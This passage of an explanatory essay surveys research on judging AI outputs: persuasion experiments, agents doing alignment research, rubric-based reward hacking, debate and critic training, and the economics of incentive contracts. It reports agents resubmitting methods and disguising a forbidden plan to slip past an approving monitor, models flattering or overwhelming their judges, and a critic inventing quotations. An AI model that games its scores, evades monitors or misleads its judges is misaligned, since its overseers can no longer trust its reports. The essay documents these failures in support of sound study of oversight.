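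They also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only the questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. Otherwise, the trained model's remaining mistakes might have been harder to recognise just because the questions were harder. On both kinds of task, the training made answers more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct. The models are two years old, so the size of the effect may be different today, but the cause remains wherever people reward answers they can't fully check.

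Bowkis and colleagues expect the same from AI systems trained to produce research that human reviewers approve of. Suppose a system writes 100 flawed papers, and reviewers recognise the flaw in 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might remove nine-tenths of the flaws they recognise and none of the others. That would leave 28 flawed papers, including the 20 that reviewers miss. The share of flawed papers they miss would rise from 20% to 71%, although they are as careful as before. The number they miss would still be 20, but it would rise if the system also learned to hide some of the flaws that reviewers used to catch.

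Reviewers may also overestimate how much evidence they have. If three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a system is safe, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 10% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think research by AI agents will have more shared errors than human research, because many of the agents will be copies of one model.

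Newer evidence shows how persuasive AI systems have become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

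The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written in their place. This improved their results by only a point, which could have been chance. In another experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

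The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. A judge could remove some of the advantage by limiting how much each side may write. This would not make the judge immune to persuasion, because the limited AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

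The experiments measured how much people changed their opinions on policy questions, which have no answer key. They don't show how often an AI system can persuade an expert that a wrong proof or a faulty experiment is right. An expert can look for evidence outside the conversation, and may have much more time than the 14 minutes these conversations typically lasted. The results are most worrying for judgements that rest mainly on how good an argument sounds.

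### The same model with and without a score

In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did research. Experts had to judge the results in one study, while the agents in the other worked towards scores that a computer could calculate.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the main question of an unpublished AI paper | Train small models to stop behaving badly in a specified way |
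| Time | Six days | Up to 48 hours, with five agents working in parallel |
| What decided success | A review by authors of the original paper | Three to five benchmarks for each kind of bad behaviour |
| Result | Both papers rejected | Improvement on all ten kinds |

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on its own computation, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1.

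The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with, but the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. After a few signals failed, it concluded that none inside the model would help. The reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap", and code that ran correctly would not have justified it.

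The agents got reviews from AI systems, as the researchers had told them to. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the experts found later, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half their money unspent. We can't tell from this whether the AI reviewer recognises good research, since it had only bad papers to review.

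Two research questions are a very small sample. The experts knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The researchers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The researchers published the expert reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same faults.

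The second study is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. Their agents tried to reduce failures such as deception and flattery in small models. An agent would propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a model with it, receive a score and try again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

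(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

The agents' target was the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 0% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving scores on two benchmarks and neglecting the third. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The leading method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Improvements from training against a single benchmark did not carry over.

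For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human proposal that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

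The agents also tried to game the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI system that had to approve it. None of the methods reported as the best came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues warn that agents more determined to avoid detection might cheat more successfully.

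Comparing the studies suggests that a score lets agents make progress where their own judgement would fail. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the tasks and tools differed, and producing a paper worthy of NeurIPS is harder than beating a proposal nobody could revise. People had also done much of the difficult work before the second study began, by deciding which behaviour was bad and building benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues describe these benchmarks as proxies, and whether a better score means that a model will behave well in use is still a fuzzy question.

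### Can people judge conceptual research?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In what he calls "number-go-up" work, like that of Anthropic's agents, the goal is to improve a score. In normal science, researchers can test ideas by experiment, and he thinks humanity has a fairly good record of judging the results. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs help much, so people can only think about the arguments, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak way to evaluate anything.

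Carlsmith's definition of conceptual research depends on which checks are available, not on how much deep thought the work requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that others could test. Much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, looks to him like normal science. He therefore hopes that AI systems can first do a great deal of research that people can check by experiment or proof, and that this will help people automate the conceptual part safely.

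In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected to the three categories. He thinks they distract from what matters, which is how easy progress is to verify. People can judge an idea by new evidence, or by their own sense of whether it is plausible and fits what they already know. Some people have a much better sense of this than others. In biology, those with good judgement may work out the truth from hints, then collect evidence until the others have to accept it.

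Philosophers have no such way to settle a dispute. According to Byrnes, bad ideas therefore survive, and the people who hold them get promoted and hire others like themselves. As a rough rule, he doubts that human institutions can make steady intellectual progress without "idiot-proof verification". If he is right, adding reviewers or finding more prestigious ones would not help much, because the same institutions would choose them.

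Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters. He kept his categories because they help explain where that ease comes from, with experiments and formal methods among the most important sources. He and Byrnes disagree little about this and more about how much of the necessary work people can check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system able to do alignment research as well as the best humans won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. Byrnes disagrees, though he says he may have a more capable system in mind. He adds that alignment research includes making sure all the pieces fit together into a workable plan, which no single experiment tests.

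John Wentworth argued that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. He looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain chemical signals and found two answers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would probably give the same two answers. He believes the shorter time is how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between cells, which the researchers mistook for reabsorption.

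Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it. Wentworth was less sure, and worried more about explanations nobody suggests. If an AI system reports that it has found nothing wrong, he has nothing to check, as with bugs in software. He says language models already fail him this way, giving polite responses that overlook serious confusions in the ideas he shows them.

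Carlsmith thinks an AI system that isn't deliberately hiding things would cause much the same trouble in other sciences, where companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Another commenter doubted that the incentives are so similar. Companies can eventually see from their revenue whether research has made AI systems more capable, and can try again if it hasn't. But people have to judge whether the systems are safe, and they may be wrong, and a serious mistake might leave no second chance. Carlsmith largely agreed, and said it was very possible that research to make AI more capable is inherently easier to automate than research to make it safe.

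## Written criteria, model judges and debate

Training a language model requires far more judgements of its answers than experts have time to give. Developers can instead ask experts to write a *rubric* in advance, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A second language model, the *model judge*, then reads each answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. An answer earns the weight of every positive criterion it meets and, ignoring the minus sign, of every negative criterion it avoids:

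score = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. Taking both can cause serious bleeding. A good answer tells him not to, because of the bleeding risk, and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. A bad answer mentions the bleeding risk, paracetamol, the pharmacist and black stools as a warning sign, but then tells him to take two ibuprofen anyway because they work better.

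| Criterion | Weight | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | Met | Met |
| Mentions paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Met | Met |
| Mentions a warning sign of bleeding | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 80% | 100% |

The judge has marked every criterion correctly, but the dangerous answer scores higher. The doctor who wrote the rubric could add a negative criterion, "recommends taking ibuprofen", with a weight of −10. The good answer would then score 90% and the bad one 50%. But an answer that covered the same four points and recommended aspirin, which also raises the risk of bleeding, would still score 100%.

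The judge can also cause a false pass. If a criterion requires the answer to name two warning signs and the judge accepts an answer that names only one, the mark is wrong even though the rubric is sound. A better judge would correct that mark but would still give the aspirin answer 100%.

### When the judge marks wrongly

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on medical and science questions with machine-generated rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers by the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83%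 of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had just started to get credit for. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Wrong share of newly credited criteria | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
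| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

These shares are probably underestimates, because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member rejected it. They are also much higher than before training, when the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. Some difference would appear even without gaming, because newly credited criteria presumably include more borderline cases, but that doesn't explain why the share kept rising. It rose by about as much when the researchers trained models two and four times as large.

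The weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training, or nearly the end. But performance on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose until about step 350, then stayed roughly level. A developer who could see only the weak judge's scores would have had no reason to stop at step 200.

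Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubrics ask for. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. In 36% of the cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a claim that was merely on the right topic.

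### When the rubric leaves something out

To find out what the rubrics had missed, the panel compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise. They had also become almost three times as long. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, as in the first version of the warfarin rubric, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing these proportions would have prevented the decline.

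The judges without rubrics also had written criteria, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller gap. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is on including things, so the steady rise in scores with the strong judge may overstate how much the answers improved.

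### An agent that overwhelmed its judge

Developers can rely less on a model judge by having an ordinary program check whatever has an exact answer. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. A program compares the agent's actions with a correct sequence, confirming, for example, that the agent replied to the right email. A model judge checks only flexible content, such as the wording of a message.

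On 450 hand-labelled records of agents at work, 99% of the attempts this combined check accepted were real successes. The figure was 53% when a model judge received all the actions and criteria at once and decided alone.

When the researchers used the combined check as a reward in training, it failed on search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. In these tasks the final message is the only action that counts, so the check depended almost entirely on the model judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated text that looked like program code. The judge could not handle this text and accepted messages that contained no meaningful information.

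Froger and colleagues added a check of the message's style, the same for every task, and the agent stopped gaming the judge in this way. The fix was simple because nobody answers such a question with a page of code, so the check could reject the code without being given the right city. It would not catch a wrong city in a well-written sentence.

Where an answer key exists, developers can also train the judge. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a model to decide whether solutions to competition mathematics problems were correct, and raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%. They left out problems that the solver always got right or always got wrong, because the judge could have earned its reward on those by guessing how hard the problem was, without looking for a mistake.

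A majority vote over many verdicts from the same judge raised accuracy to about 97.5%, and to 96% on a newer competition. More votes didn't remove the remaining errors, because the judge made the same mistakes each time.

### How two provers can help a weak judge

A judge can sometimes check a claim that she could not have worked out herself. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Computer scientists call this an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a stronger prover.

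*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second prover that tries to expose flaws in the first one's claims. Two AI systems receive a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are six primes from 1 to 16. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and Bob disputes it:

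1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She says four from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false. Bob points to the second half.
2. She splits that half, and says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to 13 to 16.
3. She says there is one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16. Bob points to 15 and 16.
4. She now has to name one of them, and says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

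The judge has only added small numbers and tested one number for primality. Counting up to a million would take 20 such steps, and counting up to a billion would take 30. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have found a false half.

A polynomial-time judge can answer questions in P on its own, and questions in NP if one prover supplies solutions to check. Irving and colleagues prove that debate extends this to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

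PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, such as checking that a large Sudoku has no solution, which may have no short proof. A debate settles this easily if both sides play perfectly, because the opponent would show a correctly filled grid if one existed.

A real opponent might fail because he didn't search well enough. Similarly, Bob can point to the false half only if he knows how many primes it contains. The theorem also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the final step and that the debaters can't falsify the evidence. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies. In practice, whether debate works depends on their central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say only experiments can show where that claim holds.

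Researchers have since tried to make the theory's assumptions more realistic. They have designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, and others meant to handle arguments too complex for either side to find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem that debate can settle, the number of places the judge has to consult in the transcript grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. This result assumes that she understands what she reads there.

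### Do debates and critiques help real judges?

Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in which two agents took turns revealing parts of a picture of a handwritten digit to a program that saw only six pixels. Debate raised the program's accuracy from 59% to 89%. Later studies also found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. In both cases, the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked, and they couldn't fake it. Results were much less consistent when the judge could see everything.

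*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied that harder case with programming and logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong solutions. The judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion, which they treated as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but before relying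 on a critic, a developer could measure whether it tells right from wrong solutions better than the judge does, and how much the judge still checks for itself.

Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. A single critique gave most of the benefit and used less computing power. Earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite found that model-written critiques help people with both code and summaries, though the models sometimes reported flaws that weren't there.

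*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with people, in which 507 participants judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

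| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single advocate for one of the statements | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single advocate argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so it isn't surprising that it didn't help. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but people who read a debate did only moderately better than a coin toss. They also started from a lower level than those who heard one advocate. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-advocate group. With so few people, the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be chance. Discussing the debate afterwards in groups brought no further improvement.

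When language models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, a judge in the minority switched from a correct answer more often than from a wrong one, but the way the panels were set up may have made it more confident in its wrong answers.

### Training with a critic

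A critic may be more useful in training, where the solver is learning what the judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge, here a weaker one, supplies the reward. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's was the remaining share.

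| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, as in over-optimisation against reward models. The solver had learned to add comments imitating the judge to its solutions, and by 60% of the way through training it did this almost every time. With a critic, such comments did not appear late in training, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

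However, the critic was also rewarded for winning. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which convinced the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although this left less room to explain subtle errors. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward still depended on winning. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made up for much of that judge's weakness, but had not helped with the standard judge.

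Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training would by default teach the players to exploit the judge. They also don't fully understand why the critic kept the judge accurate. Training took longer. The problems all had a definite final answer, so the researchers could see what was going wrong.

*Prover–verifier training* teaches the solver to write solutions that a weak judge can check. Elasky and colleagues cite an example by Kirchner and colleagues (2024). Training alternates between two models. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and a larger prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The prover also learns to write wrong solutions that look right, so that the verifier can learn to spot them.

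This should lower performance somewhat, because the prover gets less reward for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. It may replace a short, difficult method with a longer one that works less often. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar loss when they required short numbered steps to make solutions easier to check. Accuracy peaked at a lower level than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics. The loss may be worth accepting if a person has to rely on the solution, since it is hard to tell whether an argument is correct without being able to check it.

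### What the judge's consistency is worth

Rubrics and model judges greatly reduce the time people spend judging answers. A doctor can spend an hour on the warfarin rubric, and a model can then apply it to a million answers. A rubric also makes disagreements easier to settle, because two doctors who disagree about the warfarin answer can see which criterion they would change. Maintainers who disagree about a patch without a rubric may not know why.

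The hour the doctor spent on her list is still the only time anyone judged what makes advice good. If she didn't think to include aspirin, none of the million verdicts will depend on it. A human expert reading the answers might notice the aspirin anyway.

If a judge gives the same verdict every time, a trick that works once will work again, so training can reinforce it, as with the arithmetic model that learned to write "python". Debate partly avoids this because the critic learns along with the solver and may start objecting to a trick that used to fool the judge. But the judge in the DeepMind experiment never changed, and the critic learned the judge's weaknesses too.

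Critiques are most useful when the judge can confirm them, for example by dividing 15 by 3. A critic could tell the librarian that the second paragraph of her letter about late fees sounds rude. The critique might draw her attention to a sentence she had skimmed, but she would still have to decide whether the sentence was rude.

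## How strongly to reward what can be checked

A librarian can tell whether a letter about late fees is rude, and the clerk who wrote it probably can too. Suppose she promises him £200 if this month's letters are polite, then refuses to pay. He could sue, but the judge would have only the letters and two conflicting opinions of them. A promise of £1 for every letter sent would be easier to enforce, because the judge would only have to count the letters.

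Economists call the politeness of the letters *observable*, because both parties can see it, and the number of letters *verifiable*, because a court could confirm it. Gibbons (2001) explains in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that a formal contract must set terms in advance that an outsider can verify afterwards. An employer who wants to offer an enforceable bonus may therefore have to tie it to a proxy, even if everyone involved knows the proxy is poor.

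*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how employees at some American companies gamed pay schemes even though the schemes were based on verifiable figures. Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need.

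### Paying for one task out of two

An employer with a poor measure of performance can look for a better one or tie less pay to it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that it is sometimes best to tie no pay to a measure, even if it accurately measures the part of the work it covers.

One of their examples is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is courteous or careful about details. Suppose he is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee, and divides his time as the owner asks because he doesn't mind how he spends it. If she then offers a bonus for speed, he will spend all his time on speed, because an hour spent on details is just as tiring and earns him nothing extra. If a house renovated without any care is worthless to her, she would do better to offer no bonus.

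Earlier theories had explained fixed pay mainly by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom think it may explain why contracts for home renovation rarely reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify the quality they want and monitor it.

The model also supports critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, who fear that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, but only if teaching the tested skills takes effort away from teaching the others. If pupils who read well are easier to teach to reason, paying for reading scores encourages teachers to teach both. The case for fixed pay also assumes that people will do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus, because a builder who works only when paid for each result would do nothing for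 a fixed fee.

Strong incentives can work well when the measure covers most of the job. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that switched its windscreen fitters from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose, partly because the fitters worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted and kept faster ones. Gibbons adds that not all jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor.

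Employers can sometimes divide the work so that more jobs are like this. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks and weaker incentives. A library could pay one person for each book they reshelve and pay another a salary to help readers. It couldn't easily divide the work on late-fee letters this way, because the person who writes a letter also decides how polite it is.

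Ownership can also protect the parts of a job that a bonus doesn't reward. When Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing, people who ran a McDonald's or Burger King under a franchise paid the company at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee who neglects the kitchen to sell more this month damages his own business, so he has a reason to look after it, but a manager with the same incentive to sell would lack that reason.

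### How large should the bonus be?

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons simplifies the model by leaving out the worker's dislike of risk, so distortion alone determines the best bonus.

Suppose a programmer puts effort *a*₁ into making software work and effort *a*₂ into passing its tests by other means, such as storing the answers. The burden of this effort on him is ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂², so each additional unit is harder than the last. The effort is worth *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, or *f*·*a* for short, to his employer, and it raises his test score by *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂, or *g*·*a*. The employer pays him a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each point.

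The programmer increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost him as much as it earns, which gives *a*₁ = *bg*₁ and *a*₂ = *bg*₂. The surplus, which is the value of his work minus the cost of his effort, is then

*b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(*g*·*g*)

This is largest when

*b* = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g*)

With this bonus, the surplus is (*f*·*g*)²/(2*g*·*g*). If the employer could pay directly for value, the surplus would be (*f*·*f*)/2. Dividing the first by the second gives cos²*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the arrows *f* and *g*. The angle is zero if the score rewards the two kinds of effort in the same proportions as the employer values them.

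Storing answers is worth nothing to the employer, so *f* = (1, 0). The table shows the results when storing answers raises the score by different amounts.

| Effect of real work and gaming on the score, *g* | Best bonus | Share of the attainable surplus with the best bonus | Share with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | 80% | 75% |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
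| (1, 3) | 0.1 | 10% | −800% |

When *g* is (1, 1), a bonus of 1 gets the ideal amount of real work out of the programmer, but also an equal amount of gaming. He wouldn't take the job unless his total pay made up for both kinds of effort, and that compensation uses up the whole benefit to the employer. A bonus of 0.5 halves both kinds of effort. This leaves a surplus because the last units of effort require the most compensation.

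The best bonus depends on the worker as well as on the test. If a second programmer is three times as good at raising the score by gaming, *g* changes from (1, 1) to (1, 3), and the best bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Giving the second programmer a bonus of 0.5 would produce a surplus of −150% of the attainable amount, while giving the first a bonus of 0.1 would still produce 18%. An employer who doesn't know how well a worker can game the test should therefore lean towards the smaller bonus. This is also a reason for caution when a developer trains a more capable AI model on an old set of tests.

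Gibbons warns employers against choosing a measure by how closely it has followed the true value in the past. The actions that raise the measure should also raise the true value, and a past correlation may be weak evidence that they do, especially if nobody had a reason to game the measure when the data were collected. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the economy, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings can still increase them by cutting work that would pay off later.

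The formula also gives different results for gaming and neglect. Suppose the employer wants the code to be readable as well as correct, but the tests measure only correctness, so *f* is (1, 1) and *g* is (1, 0). The best bonus is 1, although the share of surplus is again only 50%. With these costs, working harder on correctness doesn't make readable code any more tiring to write, so the bonus doesn't need to be smaller. If the two compete for the programmer's time, as speed and care did for the builder, the bonus should be smaller and may have to be zero.

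### Promises that no court can enforce

An employer can also promise to pay for what she observes but couldn't prove in court. Workers will believe her only if she would lose more by breaking the promise than by paying. In Baker and colleagues' model, a company that cheats a worker out of a bonus can still offer contracts based on verifiable measures, but nobody ever again trusts it to pay for anything else.

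Suppose this trust earns a company £4,000 a year more than it could earn with a verifiable measure alone. At an interest rate of 10%, losing £4,000 every year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing £40,000 now. Workers can therefore believe a promise of a £30,000 bonus, but not one of £50,000. If a better verifiable measure reduces the value of trust to £500 a year, the largest credible bonus falls to £5,000. When the measure is nearly perfect, no discretionary bonus is credible, even one that would correct the measure's remaining faults.

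A better measure can also allow larger discretionary bonuses. If the company could not make a profit with the verifiable measure alone, breaking its word would put it out of business. Improving the measure then makes the relationship more profitable, so the company has more to lose and can credibly promise larger bonuses. Baker and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain the pay at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment. Its workers earned about half their pay from a fixed rate per item and half from a yearly bonus based on their supervisors' opinion of their cooperation, dependability and ideas. Their pay and productivity were both at least roughly twice the manufacturing average. The example fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose it as an illustration.

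A supervisor can also use her judgement to decide how much a verifiable result should count. If the programmer's manager sees that he has stored the answers, she can give his test score less weight in his bonus. The contract has to be vague enough to allow this. Both sides know how the company measures performance, but they have only an informal understanding of how the measurement affects pay.

This gives the programmer a reason to please his manager. Baker and colleagues point out that a worker may concentrate on whatever a supervisor happens to like, and that workers stop trusting the system if they suspect favouritism. In the 2000s, the economists Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found some evidence of favouritism on a British fruit farm. Managers on a fixed wage favoured the pickers they had social ties with, however able those pickers were. Once the managers' own pay depended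 on the pickers' output, they favoured the most able instead. The managers were helping pickers with their work rather than rating it, but a manager who gives friends more help may well give them better ratings too.

Lenient ratings are a more obvious problem. In 2013 about 99% of permanent staff in the US federal government, excluding senior executives, were rated "fully successful" or better. Many of them may have deserved it. But as with Strathern's upper second-class degrees, a rating that nearly everyone gets is of little use for deciding who should get a bonus. In the economists' model, the company is tempted to rate people too harshly because it saves the bonus. But a supervisor in a large organisation isn't spending her own money, and a low rating may start a quarrel with someone she works with every day.

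A *bonus pool* can remove the company's temptation to be harsh. The company commits to a total, which an outsider can verify, and the supervisor decides only how to divide it. Giving one worker more then means giving another less, which also discourages lenient ratings. But the supervisor can still give the largest share to a friend. Baker and colleagues suggest using several evaluators, since a worker can't easily cater to all their different preferences. This doesn't help with preferences the evaluators share, such as a liking for confident people.

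### Random audits

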